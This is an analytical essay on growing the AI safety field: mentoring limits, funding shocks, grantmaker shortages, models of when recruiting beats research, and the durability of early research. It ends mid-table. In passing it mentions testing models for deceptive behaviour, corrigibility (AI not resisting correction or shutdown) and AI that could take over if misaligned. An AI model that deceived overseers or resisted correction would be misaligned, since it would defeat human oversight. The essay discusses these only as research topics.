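The speed of growth matters because senior people have limited time to teach newcomers. Without that limit, if each newcomer always took the same amount of a senior colleague's time, growing quickly would only mean spending that time sooner. Suppose that only people with five years' experience can mentor, and that each takes on one newcomer a year. The field can then grow by at most 32% a year. With two newcomers each, the limit is 45%. If people could start mentoring after three years instead of five, the limit with one newcomer each would be 47%. Real limits are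 lower, because some people leave and some experienced researchers are bad at mentoring or don't want to do it.

The economist Edith Penrose described a similar limit for companies in her 1959 book *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm*. A company can't hire managers who already know how it works, so existing managers have to train new ones, and that takes time away from planning the next expansion. Once the new managers have learned the job, the company has spare management time and can grow again.

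Tests on firms have mostly supported Penrose, though not strongly. *Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context* (Tan and Mahoney, 2005) studied Japanese multinationals that had entered US industries. In industries where much of the necessary knowledge was tacit, meaning hard to write down, rapid expansion in one period reduced growth in the next. Lai (2025) found a similar pattern of rapid expansion followed by stagnation among 163 semiconductor firms. Some slowdown is likely after any unusually good period, because part of the earlier growth was probably luck. The comparison between industries is therefore more convincing than the slowdown alone, since there's no obvious reason for luck to run out faster where knowledge is tacit.

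The limit also depends on a firm's staffing and experience. *The dynamics of Japanese firm growth in U.S. Industries* found that firms were better able to keep growing from one period to the next if they sent more staff from Japan and had more experience at home before entering the US market.

### What happened when the NIH budget doubled

Between 1998 and 2003, the US government raised the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, from about $14 billion to $27 billion. Budget growth then fell to 3% in 2004 and to zero by 2007, when the budget was worth 6.6% less than in 2004 after inflation. In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) used data on grants, publications and the scientific workforce to assess what the increase achieved.

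They found no clear jump in output. The number of biomedical papers from US labs kept rising steadily. Biology and medicine got a larger share of the US basic research budget, but their share of US scientific papers didn't grow. They also cite Jacob and Lefgren, who compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant with scientists who narrowly missed one, and found that winning had only a small effect on how much they published.

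This is weak evidence that the money did little. Nobody knows how many papers there would have been without it, and counting papers ignores their quality. Scientists who narrowly missed a grant may also have found money elsewhere. Freeman and Van Reenen acknowledge that most scientists thought the doubling had sped up discovery. They conclude only that the data fit the idea that NIH would have got more science by spreading the increase over more years.

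The number of grants for new projects rose by 30% between 1997 and 2003, while the average grant rose by 59% before adjusting for inflation. The number of postdocs (researchers with doctorates in temporary posts) rose quickly, while the number of principal investigators, who run the labs, barely changed. The gap is smaller in another of the paper's comparisons, where the number of postdocs in biology rose by 18% and the number of senior faculty in the life sciences rose by 13%.

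When the budget stopped growing, the people who had trained during the boom competed for fewer grants. From 2003 to 2006, applications for new projects rose by 18% and awards fell by 20%, so the success rate dropped from 24% to 16%. Scientists responded by submitting more proposals each, which left them less time for research and for reviewing others' proposals.

Much of this harm came from growth stopping suddenly, not from the field having grown fast. When growth slows, the number of new recruits can collapse even if the field never shrinks. If a field of 1,100 people grows by 40%, it takes on 440 people that year. If growth then slows to 10%, the field, now 1,540 people, takes on 154 the next year, so openings for newcomers fall by 65%.

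Freeman and Van Reenen recommend gradual increases because they expect the cost of expansion to rise more than proportionately with its speed. They suggest that building five labs at once is probably more than five times as disruptive as building one. They assume this in their model and don't estimate it from the NIH data. They also accept that a sharp increase is sometimes better (*Be Careful What You Wish For*, Issues in Science and Technology, 2008).

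Fast growth can be better than gradual growth because gradual growth delays useful work. Suppose a field can take on 1,000 people now or 200 a year for five years, and that the time experienced people lose to training rises with the square of the number who join in a year. By the end of the fifth year, the recruits will have done 2,000 more person-years of work if they all join now. Taking them all on now is better if training 200 people in a year takes less than 100 person-years of experienced people's time, or half a year for each recruit. If it takes exactly that much, the two plans do equally well over five years or more, but with a two-year deadline, the fast plan leaves the field 500 person-years worse off than taking on no one, while the gradual plan leaves it 400 better off.

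The NIH budget grew by about 12% a year after general inflation, which is slow compared with 40% growth in AI safety staff. But NIH was already funding a huge workforce and needed tens of thousands of people with specific training. AI safety is small enough to draw on a much larger pool of machine-learning researchers, most of whom already know how to do research but need to learn about the problem.

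### Higher pay for the same people

Some of a larger research budget goes into higher salaries for people who would have done the work anyway. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used wage data from a large US household survey and found that scientists' and engineers' pay rose significantly with government research spending, especially for physicists, aeronautical engineers and others in defence-related work.

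His data covered 1968 to 1994, according to Postrel's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999). She adds that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defence, didn't get the same rises. This makes it harder to explain the result by a booming economy that raised every engineer's pay.

Training a scientist takes years, so in the short run funders mostly compete for existing scientists, which raises their pay. Goolsbee calculates that the usual estimates of what government research money achieves may therefore be 30% to 50% too high. Companies without government money also have to pay their scientists more, so they can afford less research.

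Goolsbee accepts that higher pay eventually attracts more people into science. In AI safety, how much new funding raises pay probably depends on whom an organisation wants to hire. A hundred more jobs for ordinary machine-learning engineers should barely change what they earn, because AI companies and other employers hire so many of them. But no other field trains people with ten years' experience of safety research. If two non-profits bid for the same researcher, the field pays more and gets the same research. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the recent money has gone into raising pay like this.

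### Senior researchers and managers

AI safety organisations describe a shortage much like Penrose's. John Teichman of MATS, which runs research fellowships, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at the end of 2025. He reports in *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* that a major constraint on technical organisations was a lack of senior people to supervise junior ones. Even organisations with money couldn't take on many juniors without supervising them badly, so they hired people who needed little supervision and preferred those a trusted colleague had already worked with.

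This makes the shortage harder to end, because organisations that hire only experienced people don't train newcomers. Fellowships partly make up for this, but some employers told Teichman that three months was often too short to tell who could work independently.

The interviews give impressions rather than measurements, and employers in most fields would like more senior applicants than they get. Some large organisations also had the capacity to supervise more people, but internal rules on headcount stopped them from hiring.

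Organisations need managers as well as mentors. MATS's earlier *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024), based on 31 interviews, found that teams of fewer than ten mostly wanted people who could run experiments, while teams of 10 to 30 also prioritised managers and communicators. A field whose organisations are growing will therefore run short of managers even if it has plenty of researchers. In *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), the careers organisation 80,000 Hours calls research management a substantial bottleneck, partly because people who care about AI safety usually want to do the research themselves.

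Managers should be easier to recruit from outside the field than senior researchers, since 80,000 Hours thinks experienced project managers and executive coaches can do the job well without being great researchers. But in *New talent is coming to AI safety*, 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in areas such as law, technology and consulting called entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. Japanese firms could ease their shortage by transferring head-office staff who already knew the company, but AI safety has no comparable source of staff.

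The organisations that train newcomers are also growing quickly. MATS plans to double in size within a year by filling more than 40 full-time posts, according to its job advertisement *Recruiting Lead*. If it succeeds, at least half of its staff will have been there for less than a year.

### Too few people to give the money away

Only about 30 to 60 people worldwide were working as AI safety grantmakers in spring 2026. They find projects, judge whether to fund them and often recruit people to start new ones. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Coefficient Giving estimates that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. It says that when it hires one fewer person, that money usually sits unspent for another year. It often hires fewer people than it planned to. Several of its successful grantmakers came straight from university,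 but it says it can hire only a limited number of recent graduates before it needs more experienced managers.

Some readers of the post doubted that there was a shortage of grantmakers. One divided an estimated 1,400 people in the field by 50 grantmakers and got 28 people per grantmaker, which didn't seem like a heavy load. The reader added that many grants are renewals and many safety researchers work at companies that don't need grants. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that the comparison should include people who would work on AI safety if someone funded them. Finding a founder for a new organisation also takes far longer than assessing an application.

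Another reader named five established groups that he thought could use an extra $10 million, and asked why they still had room for more funding if money was available. The reply was that some groups wanted to rely less on Coefficient Giving, others couldn't use more money well enough to meet its standard, and others were waiting for staff to review them. Only the last reason is clear evidence of a shortage of grantmakers.

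Funders could also give money away faster by checking less. *What's wrong with grantmaking?* notes that Coefficient Giving regularly takes months to evaluate a grant. It proposes that specialists work out what the field needs and design the projects, so that grantmakers only have to judge whether a particular person can carry out the plan. That would spread the work among more people, but according to the post, good strategists are scarce and usually busy with other important jobs.

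Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled in a year, and Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, went from 4 grantmakers to 10. At least 60% of each team had been there for less than a year. One commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* had the impression that AI safety funders were investigating grants less rigorously than a year before. If that is right, some of the harm from fast growth is that grants get worse rather than slower.

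### Selection and shared standards

Fast growth may also lower the quality of recruits. Many fellowships leave places unfilled despite receiving many applications, so their organisers evidently think the next-best applicants aren't good enough.

Programmes may be too selective, because it's hard to predict who will do good research. Suppose applicants' scores and later performance both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5. If a programme accepts the top 3%, those people will perform on average 1.13 standard deviations better than the typical applicant. If it accepts the top 6%, the additional people will perform on average 0.85 standard deviations better, and many of them will outperform people in the first group. The correlation is a guess, and the drop in average performance would matter more if a few exceptional people did most of the valuable work and the scores could identify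 them.

The calculation assumes that the applicants stay the same, but a sudden increase in funding can change who applies. *The funding conversation we left unfinished* looks back to early 2022, when the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX were giving large sums to projects linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. It quotes an April 2022 post about people who boasted online that they had won grants by pretending to care about a cause, and about groups that shared tips for getting through the selection. These are anecdotes, and nobody counted how many grants went to such people.

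A commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* points out that a funder with new money often finds the most value in unfamiliar projects by untested people, where cheating is also easiest. The commenter suggests asking applicants to show useful work they have already done on the problem. This would put off people who only want the money, but would also favour those who could afford to work unpaid. Another commenter thinks that too much money is a good problem to have, and that people can adapt as it arrives.

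Shared standards are harder to observe. Newcomers learn from experienced colleagues which questions are worth asking and what counts as convincing evidence. MATS calls this judgement, known as research taste, perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop. When half the people in a field joined less than two years ago, many newcomers have to learn it from each other. They might pick up habits that get papers accepted but don't reduce risk. They might also drop bad habits that their experienced colleagues never questioned, so the effect could be good or bad.

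### Benefits of growth

Expansion has drawbacks, but it also makes some work more worthwhile. Suppose that building a shared collection of models for testing safety methods takes 20 person-years, and that using it saves each researcher 5% of their time. In a field of 100 people, the collection saves 5 person-years a year, so it takes four years to save as much time as it took to build. In a field of 1,100, this takes less than five months. Larger fields also have enough work for specialists, such as engineers who only maintain research software, whereas a team of five never would.

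These benefits come from size, so a field that grows slowly gets them too, but later. There is some evidence that growing fast can itself help. The economist Petrus Johannes Verdoorn found in 1949 that when production grew by about 10%, output per worker tended to rise by 4.5%. But the productivity gains may have caused the growth, since more productive firms can charge less and sell more. It's also easier to see how a factory gains from making more of the same thing than how a research field does.

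Newcomers who open up a new subfield are probably the strongest argument for fast growth. A security engineer who starts working on preventing the theft of AI models brings skills that most safety researchers lack, needs less teaching from them and doesn't compete with them for problems. Ten such engineers may strain the field less than one more student who wants to join an established interpretability team.

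### What changes when growth slows

The shortage of mentors will last as long as the field grows by 40% a year, even as today's juniors become seniors. The number of people with at least five years' experience grows by 40% a year, but so does the number of newcomers, so the experienced share stays at 19%. If growth slowed to 10%, that share would rise to 38% after three years and 62% after five, still assuming that nobody leaves. The burden of training newcomers therefore goes away a few years after growth slows, and by then the field will have many more people who can teach.

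Salaries should also stop rising so fast once more people have had time to train. The effects of poor hiring decisions last longer, because organisations rarely dismiss everyone they would have rejected in a year of slower growth. Weak research standards could last longest, since each new group of researchers learns partly by copying what the previous group published.

A sudden stop can also do lasting damage to people's careers, but organisations can prepare while money is plentiful. Freeman and Van Reenen suggest adding a little to each research grant for a reserve that supports researchers when spending levels off. An organisation with a constant budget that saves 5% of it each year for five years can cover three months of spending. If its budget has been growing by 40% a year, the same saving rate covers only about seven weeks, because the earlier contributions came from smaller budgets.

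## When is building the field worth more than doing the research?

Someone who wants more safety research can do it themselves or persuade others to do it. The best-known argument for persuading others comes from Matt Wage's *The haste consideration* (2012), which is about doing good in general and doesn't mention AI. Wage thought that most people, if they were strategic about it, could convince someone at least as effective as themselves in less than two years.

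He compared two lives. In one, you do nothing useful for two years and then spend the rest of your life doing as much good as you can. In the other, you spend the two years persuading someone at least as effective as you, who would otherwise have done no good, to do as much good as they can, and then you stop. The second life does at least as much good as the first, because the recruit takes your place. Your next two years are therefore worth at least as much as all your later years put together. This holds even if you would have recruited ten people in the first life, since your recruit would do something just as good.

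The conclusion follows, but it compares recruiting with doing nothing. A researcher who spends two years recruiting someone gives up two years of research. With forty years left, the two of them then work for 38 years each and do 76 years of research, compared with 40 for one researcher working alone. With four years left, both options give four years of research, and with three years left, recruiting gives two and working alone gives three.

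Ord suggested in 2014 that an extra hour of early movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later work. That is plausible over a whole career. Forty years of full-time work is about 80,000 hours, so a recruiter would have to bring in one person for every 800 hours, or five months, of effort. If only five years remain, the recruiter would need one every two and a half weeks. Ord was thinking about decades, and cited a survey in which the experts' median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2040.

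### When to stop recruiting

In the simplest model, everyone knows the deadline, all researchers are equally productive and returns don't diminish. One person recruiting full time brings in g new people a year. With T years left, a month of recruiting brings in g/12 of a person, who then does research for T years. That adds g × T months of research, which is more than the month of research given up as long as T is greater than 1/g. So people should recruit until 1/g years before the deadline and do research after that. At g = 0.25, they should switch four years before the deadline, and at g = 0.5, two years before.

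The switching date is the same whether or not the recruits also recruit, because nobody should be recruiting in the last 1/g years. But the total amount of research differs a lot. Suppose one person starts ten years before the deadline. At g = 0.5, this leads to 10 years of research if they never recruit, 26 if they recruit until the switching date and their recruits go straight into research, and 109 if all the recruits also recruit until that date. At g = 0.25, the totals with recruiting are 14.5 years if the recruits go straight into research and 18 if they also recruit.

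Nobody knows g for AI safety. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* (2026) gives figures for BlueDot Impact, which has seven staff and has run AI safety courses since 2021. More than 7,000 people have taken part, and nearly 1,000 now work full-time in AI safety. 80,000 Hours supposes that the courses made each of those 1,000 about 10% more likely to join the field, and counts this as nearly 100 careers. If seven people working for five years produced those careers, g would be nearly 3, and recruiting would beat research until four months before the deadline. If the courses made people only 1% more likely to join, g would be about 0.3, and the switch to research would come three and a half years before the deadline.

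The 1,000 roles are also hard to reconcile with the headcount of 1,100 for the whole field in 2025. Either BlueDot's former students make up most of the field, or 80,000 Hours uses a much broader definition of an AI safety role. Some of the students may have worked in the field before they took a course.

### Training, crowding and an uncertain deadline

If a recruit needs a year of training before doing any useful research, the switch has to come a year earlier. If training also takes half a year of an experienced colleague's time, the switch has to come another half a year earlier. A year may be too pessimistic. Asya Bergal, in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), says that people, including some university students, often do useful work within a year of first getting involved. Bergal makes field-building grants at Coefficient Giving, so she sees many newcomers, though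 probably more of those who succeed than those who fail.

Crowding also weakens the case for recruiting, because recruits will do their research when the field is larger. The table assumes headcount grows by 40% a year.

| What the model includes | Years before the deadline to switch, g = 0.25 | Years before the deadline to switch, g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the deadline | 4 | 2 |
| A year of training | 5 | 3 |
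| A year of training and half a year of a colleague's time | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Crowding with λ = 0.6 | 5.7 | 2.3 |
| Crowding with λ = 0.6, training and a colleague's time | 9.8 | 4.6 |
| Crowding severe enough that η = 1 | recruiting is never worth it | 3.3 |

In the last row, the marginal return falls by 29% a year, so all of a recruit's future research is worth less than three years of research today. Finding a recruit takes four years at g = 0.25, so doing the research is worth more. If returns fall only because the easy problems run out, and the deadline is known, the timing of research doesn't matter and the first row applies.

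An uncertain deadline can change the answer even more. If the deadline has the same chance of arriving every year, there is no date at which to switch, because the expected time left never changes. The choice then depends on whether g is high enough. If the yearly chance is 10%, for example, a recruit who starts next year can expect to do nine years of work, so recruiting is better than research if g is above 0.11.

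That assumes every year of research before the deadline is equally valuable. With logarithmic returns and 40% growth, delaying a year of research by one year reduces its value by 36%. The recruit's career is then worth only 1.8 years of research done now, so g has to be above 0.56 for recruiting to be worth more than research. If the recruit also needs a year of training, g has to be above 0.86. Someone who brings in one new person every two years should therefore recruit under the first set of assumptions and do research under the second, even though the chance of the deadline is the same in both.

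A rule like this can only help one more person choose between recruiting and research, given what everyone else is doing, because g falls as more people recruit. If g stayed high and everyone followed the rule, nobody would do research.

### More people, faster growth or a higher ceiling

If a field of 100 people grows by 25% a year, adding ten people now puts it about five months ahead, because it would otherwise have taken that long to reach 110. After five years, it has about 30 more people than it would have had. But this assumes that newcomers join because of the people already there. If they join because they read about AI in the news, the field still has only ten extra people after five years.

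If the field will eventually level off, an early recruit only helps it reach the same size sooner. The table compares three 10% changes in a field of 100 people with room for 1,000. Growth would be 25% a year with unlimited room, but it slows as the field fills up. The figures are extra person-years of work by the deadline.

| Years until the deadline | Ten more people now | Growth of 27.5% instead of 25% | Room for 1,100 instead of 1,000 |
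|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 76 | 39 | 7 |
| 10 | 200 | 210 | 63 |
| 20 | 380 | 680 | 590 |

Recruiting ten people early is worth more over five years than raising the field's growth rate or its ceiling, but over several decades either of those is worth far more. The ten recruits never add more than about 430 person-years in total, however distant the deadline, while a higher ceiling eventually adds 100 every year. The three changes probably don't cost the same, so the table can't show which is the best use of money.

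Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *How valuable is movement growth?*, models people by their awareness of a movement (how much they know about it) and their inclination (how well disposed they are towards it). If the movement has a natural maximum size, he favours raising awareness, though this can only bring people in sooner. Otherwise, improving inclination may often do more, because it can change how many people ever join.

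Research can improve inclination too, by showing that there is useful work to do. Cotton-Barratt thought research meant to show this might be one of the most effective forms of movement building in areas without a track record. He concluded that young movements should pay close attention to growth and that direct work is usually better in mature ones. AI safety is somewhere in between, since it is no longer tiny but still growing fast.

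Most fellowships add people to the field, but they raise its growth rate only if their alumni go on to recruit, train or employ others. Some are now trying to make that happen, such as MATS (2026), which has a new track for people who want to found organisations or do field-building. Other programmes may raise the ceiling by creating new kinds of work. The Tarbell Fellowship, for example, trains writers to cover AI and pays for them to work in newsrooms, so its fellows don't compete for research jobs.

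### What happens to the people in these programmes

MATS reports that 80% of the people who finished its program before 2025 work on AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded start-ups in the area that are still active. But "working on AI safety" can mean several things. In a survey of its early cohorts (MATS, 2024), 78% of respondents were doing alignment work, including 29% of respondents who were doing it independently, which can mean a short grant and no employer. Only 46% of alumni replied. If the others were half as likely to be doing alignment work, the share among all alumni was 57%.

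A smaller group who stayed on for extra months in 2024 show what an early career can look like. Within five months, 61% were working full time on AI safety, according to MATS. A third of the group were independent researchers, 22% were doing PhDs and only 6% had jobs at technical safety organisations. By that December, 17% had not found employment.

Less is known about other programmes. Among 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS and one at the research centre GovAI, the share working in AI safety also seems to be about 80%. That figure is based on one person's quick judgements about what counted as safety work, and it may not hold for short or remote fellowships. About 11% of the 647 went on to do another fellowship, so some people may count as a success for two programmes.

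### Would they have joined anyway?

A programme's value depends on what its participants would have done without it, which the 80% figure doesn't measure. Suppose 80 out of 100 fellows go on to work in AI safety, with five years left until the deadline. If 40 of them would have joined anyway but started six months later, the programme adds 220 person-years of work. If 75 would have joined anyway with the same delay, it adds about 63. Selective programmes probably recruit more people who would have joined anyway, because the strongest applicants often have the best chance of finding another way in.

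Participants' own accounts help a little. In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents said their publications "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, but "possibly" is a weak claim. The founder of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, says the organisation definitely wouldn't exist without MATS. A respondent connected with another new organisation, Timaeus, thought something like its research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but over a year later.

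Bergal relies on a 2023 survey by Coefficient Giving of 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. When asked for the four most important influences on their careers, 60% of them named at least one programme or organisation that her team was funding. University groups were the most common answer, at 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours at 20%. This is good evidence that such programmes influence people's careers, and some evidence that the field's growth comes from inside it.

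The survey is much weaker evidence of how many people the programmes added. It didn't cover people who met the same groups and chose other careers. Bergal also warns that she found some respondents through field-building organisations, and that they knew who was asking. Someone who names four influences might have joined after any three of them. Neel Nanda, who now does safety research at Google DeepMind, lists a novel, a summer camp, a student group, a careers call, three internships and a mentor at Anthropic. If every programme on lists like his counts the whole career as its own result, their combined total will be several times the actual number of researchers.

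In 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research and field-building non-profit, commissioned models to try to quantify this. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* covers a university group, an undergraduate course, research stipends and a fellowship. It measures their benefit in quality-adjusted research years, which give more weight to the work of better researchers. A similar model for professionals tentatively found that field-building compared well with paying a scientist for a year or a PhD student for five.

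The models state their assumptions, but some of them matter more than any data. One is that a scientist's work is worth about ten times as much as a PhD student's. In the discussion of *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, someone defended this figure using citation counts, which are a doubtful measure of whether research reduces risk. If the true ratio is three, the assumption overstates the value of paying a scientist, relative to paying a student, more than threefold. One reader also couldn't find the factor of ten in the published code, where every ability setting seemed to be 1.

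The best test would be to compare people who narrowly got into a programme with people who narrowly missed, as Jacob and Lefgren did for NIH grants. Even this would measure the effect only on people near the cut-off, who may gain more or less than the strongest applicants.

Without such a test, total spending gives only a rough idea of the cost per recruit. Bergal's team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. A field of 1,100 people that grows by 40% a year gains 440 in the next year. If the grants were responsible for all 440, each recruit cost about $340,000. If they were responsible for a quarter, each cost about $1.4 million. Some of the money helped people who were already in the field, so neither figure is a good estimate of what the next recruit costs.

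### Recruiting gets harder

Nine years after Wage's essay, *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong* reported that hardly anyone in effective altruism still believed the argument. The movement's growth had fallen from more than 50% a year around 2010 to about 10% in 2018–2020. The post's author had also found close friends much easier to recruit than other friends, and recruiting easier at university than afterwards. The post suggests that some students should spend only about a month on recruiting, and others about a year.

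Suppose the first recruit takes three months to find and each later one takes twice as long as the one before. It's worth looking for the next recruit only if the time left after finding them is longer than the search. With two years until the deadline, a person should stop after two recruits, which takes nine months. With five years, they should find three, which takes 21 months. With ten years, they should find only one more, for a total of four recruits in almost four years.

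According to the post, growth had also tailed off in AI safety. If so, it picked up again after 2022. Growth will have to slow eventually. Levelling off weakened Wage's argument in effective altruism, but it won't weaken the argument much in AI safety if the deadline comes first.

More interest in AI safety may not make the field much bigger, because fellowships already turn away many applicants and few senior people can supervise juniors. If there are 1,000 good applicants for 400 openings, finding another 100 gives employers more choice but adds almost nobody to the field. Someone who founds an organisation with ten jobs, or trains five new mentors, could add more people.

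Even so, too few people seem to be doing this work. The field-building organisations Kairos and Constellation estimate that only about 300 people will do AI safety fellowships outside research in 2026, compared with about 2,000 in research. 80,000 Hours reports that one institute received thousands of applications for a round of its policy fellowship but only a few qualified applicants for a job helping to run the fellowship. Bergal thinks many of the people large safety organisations are now hiring could help found field-building organisations and would do more good there.

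Bergal and 80,000 Hours both work in field-building, so one would expect them to favour it, but some researchers agree with them. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, says he can't tell whether Redwood or MATS has done more for technical safety research, and that MATS looks at least competitive. He is less sure than Bergal how many of the new hires could lead a field-building organisation. In 2021, Bergal thought her team's grants were several times, perhaps ten times, as valuable as grants for technical research, but she now sees much better opportunities in technical research than she did then.

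People can split their working week between research and building the field. If the first recruits are the easiest to recruit, a researcher who spends a few hours a week advising students may add more per hour than a full-time recruiter. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, thinks researchers should spend more of their time this way.

### Is a bigger field always better?

In a foreword he added in 2017, Cotton-Barratt wrote that he had left out an important cost. Larger movements must spend more effort on communication and coordination, so a movement that doubles in size might produce much less than twice the value. Some problems may need only the people best placed to work on them, and a larger crowd could get in their way. This is a stronger objection to mass publicity than to a programme that finds fifty security engineers.

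Ord worried that rapid growth could change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse. MATS answered similar concerns in 2023 by saying it was trying to expand the field only as fast as was prudent, and that rapid growth is a bigger risk if advanced AI is further away. The second point makes sense for damage that builds up slowly, such as falling standards of discussion. But if advanced AI is close, recruits also have less time to be useful, so a short timeline doesn't automatically favour growth.

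New members may also keep the views they arrived with. *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong* describes people who joined effective altruism for one cause and then resented it when leaders began to stress another. A reply gives an example in which this matters less than it seems. Suppose a year of recruiting produces two years of work, and you later discover a cause ten times as good. If only a quarter of the recruits' work moves to the new cause, that half-year is worth five years on the old one, so recruiting would still have been five times as good as spending the year on the old cause yourself.

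In this example, recruiting beats a year on the old cause as long as more than 5% of the recruits' effort moves to the new one. The post's author accepted the point but thought recruiting was a poor way to prepare for a change of mind, because few recruits change their minds and recruiters have less time to question their own views. Organisers can reduce the problem by presenting AI safety as a set of open questions, though the author said effective altruism tried this and its members' views hardened anyway.

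The most serious objection is that training people in AI safety may also supply workers to the companies that build more powerful AI. In the 2024 survey, only one respondent (1.4%) said they worked on AI capabilities, though MATS later listed two more alumni who replied too late to count. That share may have grown since. In a comment on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, someone from MATS says that, in its later career data, eight alumni have safety jobs for every one in capabilities. About 4.5% of the 647 people in the wider group were at leading AI companies outside the safety teams.

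The usual reply is that safety is the smaller field. If there are 1,000 safety researchers and 10,000 capabilities researchers, a programme that sends 500 people to each grows safety by 50% and capabilities by 5%. If the programme instead sends eight people into safety for every one it sends into capabilities, it is harmful overall only if the average person who goes into capabilities does more than eight times as much harm as the average safety researcher does good.

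Building the field might be worth more than doing research for a few people, even if it isn't for most. One commenter argues that concern about AI risk helped lead to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that field-building has probably done far more harm than good so far if those companies count as its results. Bergal replies that anyone who blames field-building for the companies should also credit it with the whole movement to prevent catastrophe. She thinks that without it the world would face the same dangers with less warning and hardly any more time. Nobody can check that, and another commenter makes a similar reply but still finds it plausible that the overall effect was negative.

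Her other point is easier to accept. AI companies now attract so much money and talent that a few more trained people speed them up much less than they would have in 2015. A programme can also affect where its alumni go through the mentors it works with, the employers it invites and the people it admits.

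## Will research done now still matter once AI systems do the research?

A new AI safety researcher may have to choose a topic years before anyone knows which topics will matter. Ord argued in a 2014 essay that this nearsightedness should affect what people do first. After ten years, a researcher may learn that they worked on the wrong risk or the wrong part of it, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. They might also have had better tools if they had waited.

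Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have if done later. But he thought other kinds of work gain from an early start. Course setting, or working out what direction a field should take, prevents more wasted effort the sooner someone does it. Self-improvement, such as getting a degree or making an organisation run better, brings benefits for longer. Growth produces money and people that can go wherever they turn out to be needed. He guessed that early work on growth or course setting could be worth ten times as much. If both guesses use the same baseline, the best use of an early year could be a hundred times as valuable as the worst. His low estimate for early research excluded research that serves these other purposes, for example by showing whether a risk is credible.

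His guesses were for a horizon of 25 to 35 years. If research loses a fixed percentage of its value for each year it is done before the deadline, and research done 25 years early is worth a tenth as much as research done at the end, then research keeps 40% of its value if done ten years early and 63% if done five years early. Less crowding can outweigh this loss. If λ is 0.5 and headcount grows by 40% a year, a year of work done ten years early would still be worth about twice as much as one done at the end.

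### Early research that lasted, and early research that didn't

Learning from human preferences is a clear case of early safety research that people later used. In June 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train a system by showing people pairs of its attempts and asking which was better. With about 900 comparisons, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. The first paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, came out the same month, so nobody had yet built the models that would make the method famous. Meta later used over 1.4 million human comparisons to train its chatbot Llama 2-Chat, according to *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026).

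It's harder to say how much the method reduced risk. Companies wanted chatbots that follow instructions, so they would probably have found something similar without help from safety researchers. The method also made AI products more useful, which may have sped up the industry.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked, had meanwhile focused on the mathematics of idealised reasoners. In 2016 its researchers showed how such a reasoner could assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before proving them. This work, known as logical induction, plays no visible part in how companies train or test language models. In 2024 MIRI said it would concentrate on policy and communication because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time. Safety researchers still use some of MIRI's concepts, such as corrigibility, a term from a 2015 MIRI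 paper for an AI system's property of not resisting when people correct it or switch it off.

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI proposed studying how people might supervise AI systems smarter than themselves by having a weak model supervise a strong one. In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set AI agents to work on the same problem, and the agents did far better than methods from earlier papers. Those methods had lasted only a few years, but researchers were still using the problem and the way of scoring it.

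Three famous cases can't show what a typical early project was worth, but they do suggest that the value of early projects varied a lot. If nine in ten early projects come to nothing and the other is as useful as later work, early projects are on average worth a tenth as much as later ones, as Ord guessed, even though no single project is worth that amount.

### Ord's view in 2026

In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord gives 2038 as his median date for AI that doubles the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned. His 80% range is from 3 to 100 years away. The survey he relied on in 2014 had a median of 2040 for roughly human-level AI. The two dates are for somewhat different things, but they suggest that the expected wait has fallen from 26 years to 12 mainly because 12 years have passed.

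He now thinks people working on AI risk probably undervalue projects that take five years or more, such as founding an organisation or starting a new field. He thinks there is about a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives within five years, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had.

Ord adds that direct work may be more neglected now than later, and that this can matter more than the risk of finishing too late. The growth figures support this. If headcount keeps growing by 40% a year, crowding could halve the marginal return in five years even at η = 0.4, a bigger loss than the 20% from the risk of finishing too late. Ord guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should still choose it about half the time.

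Ord's examples of long projects are encouraging, but he chose ones that worked. In 2009, he helped launch Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have joined. About ten years ago, Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Nobody has counted the organisations and fields from those years that failed to grow.

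### If AI research adds to human research

Nearsightedness includes the possibility that people will later build better tools, and the most important of these may be AI systems that do the research themselves. The 2025 post *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes two ways to think about how such systems would affect the value of human work. In the additive model, making AI safe takes a certain amount of research, and it doesn't matter whether people or AI systems do it.

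With 40% growth, people would complete a total of 20,700 researcher-years of safety research by a deadline at the end of 2030. The table assumes this total and shows the value of one more human researcher-year if AI systems also contribute research of equal quality before the deadline, relative to its value if they contribute nothing.

| Researcher-years done by AI systems | η = 0.4 | η = 0.7 | η = 1 |
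|---|---|---|---|
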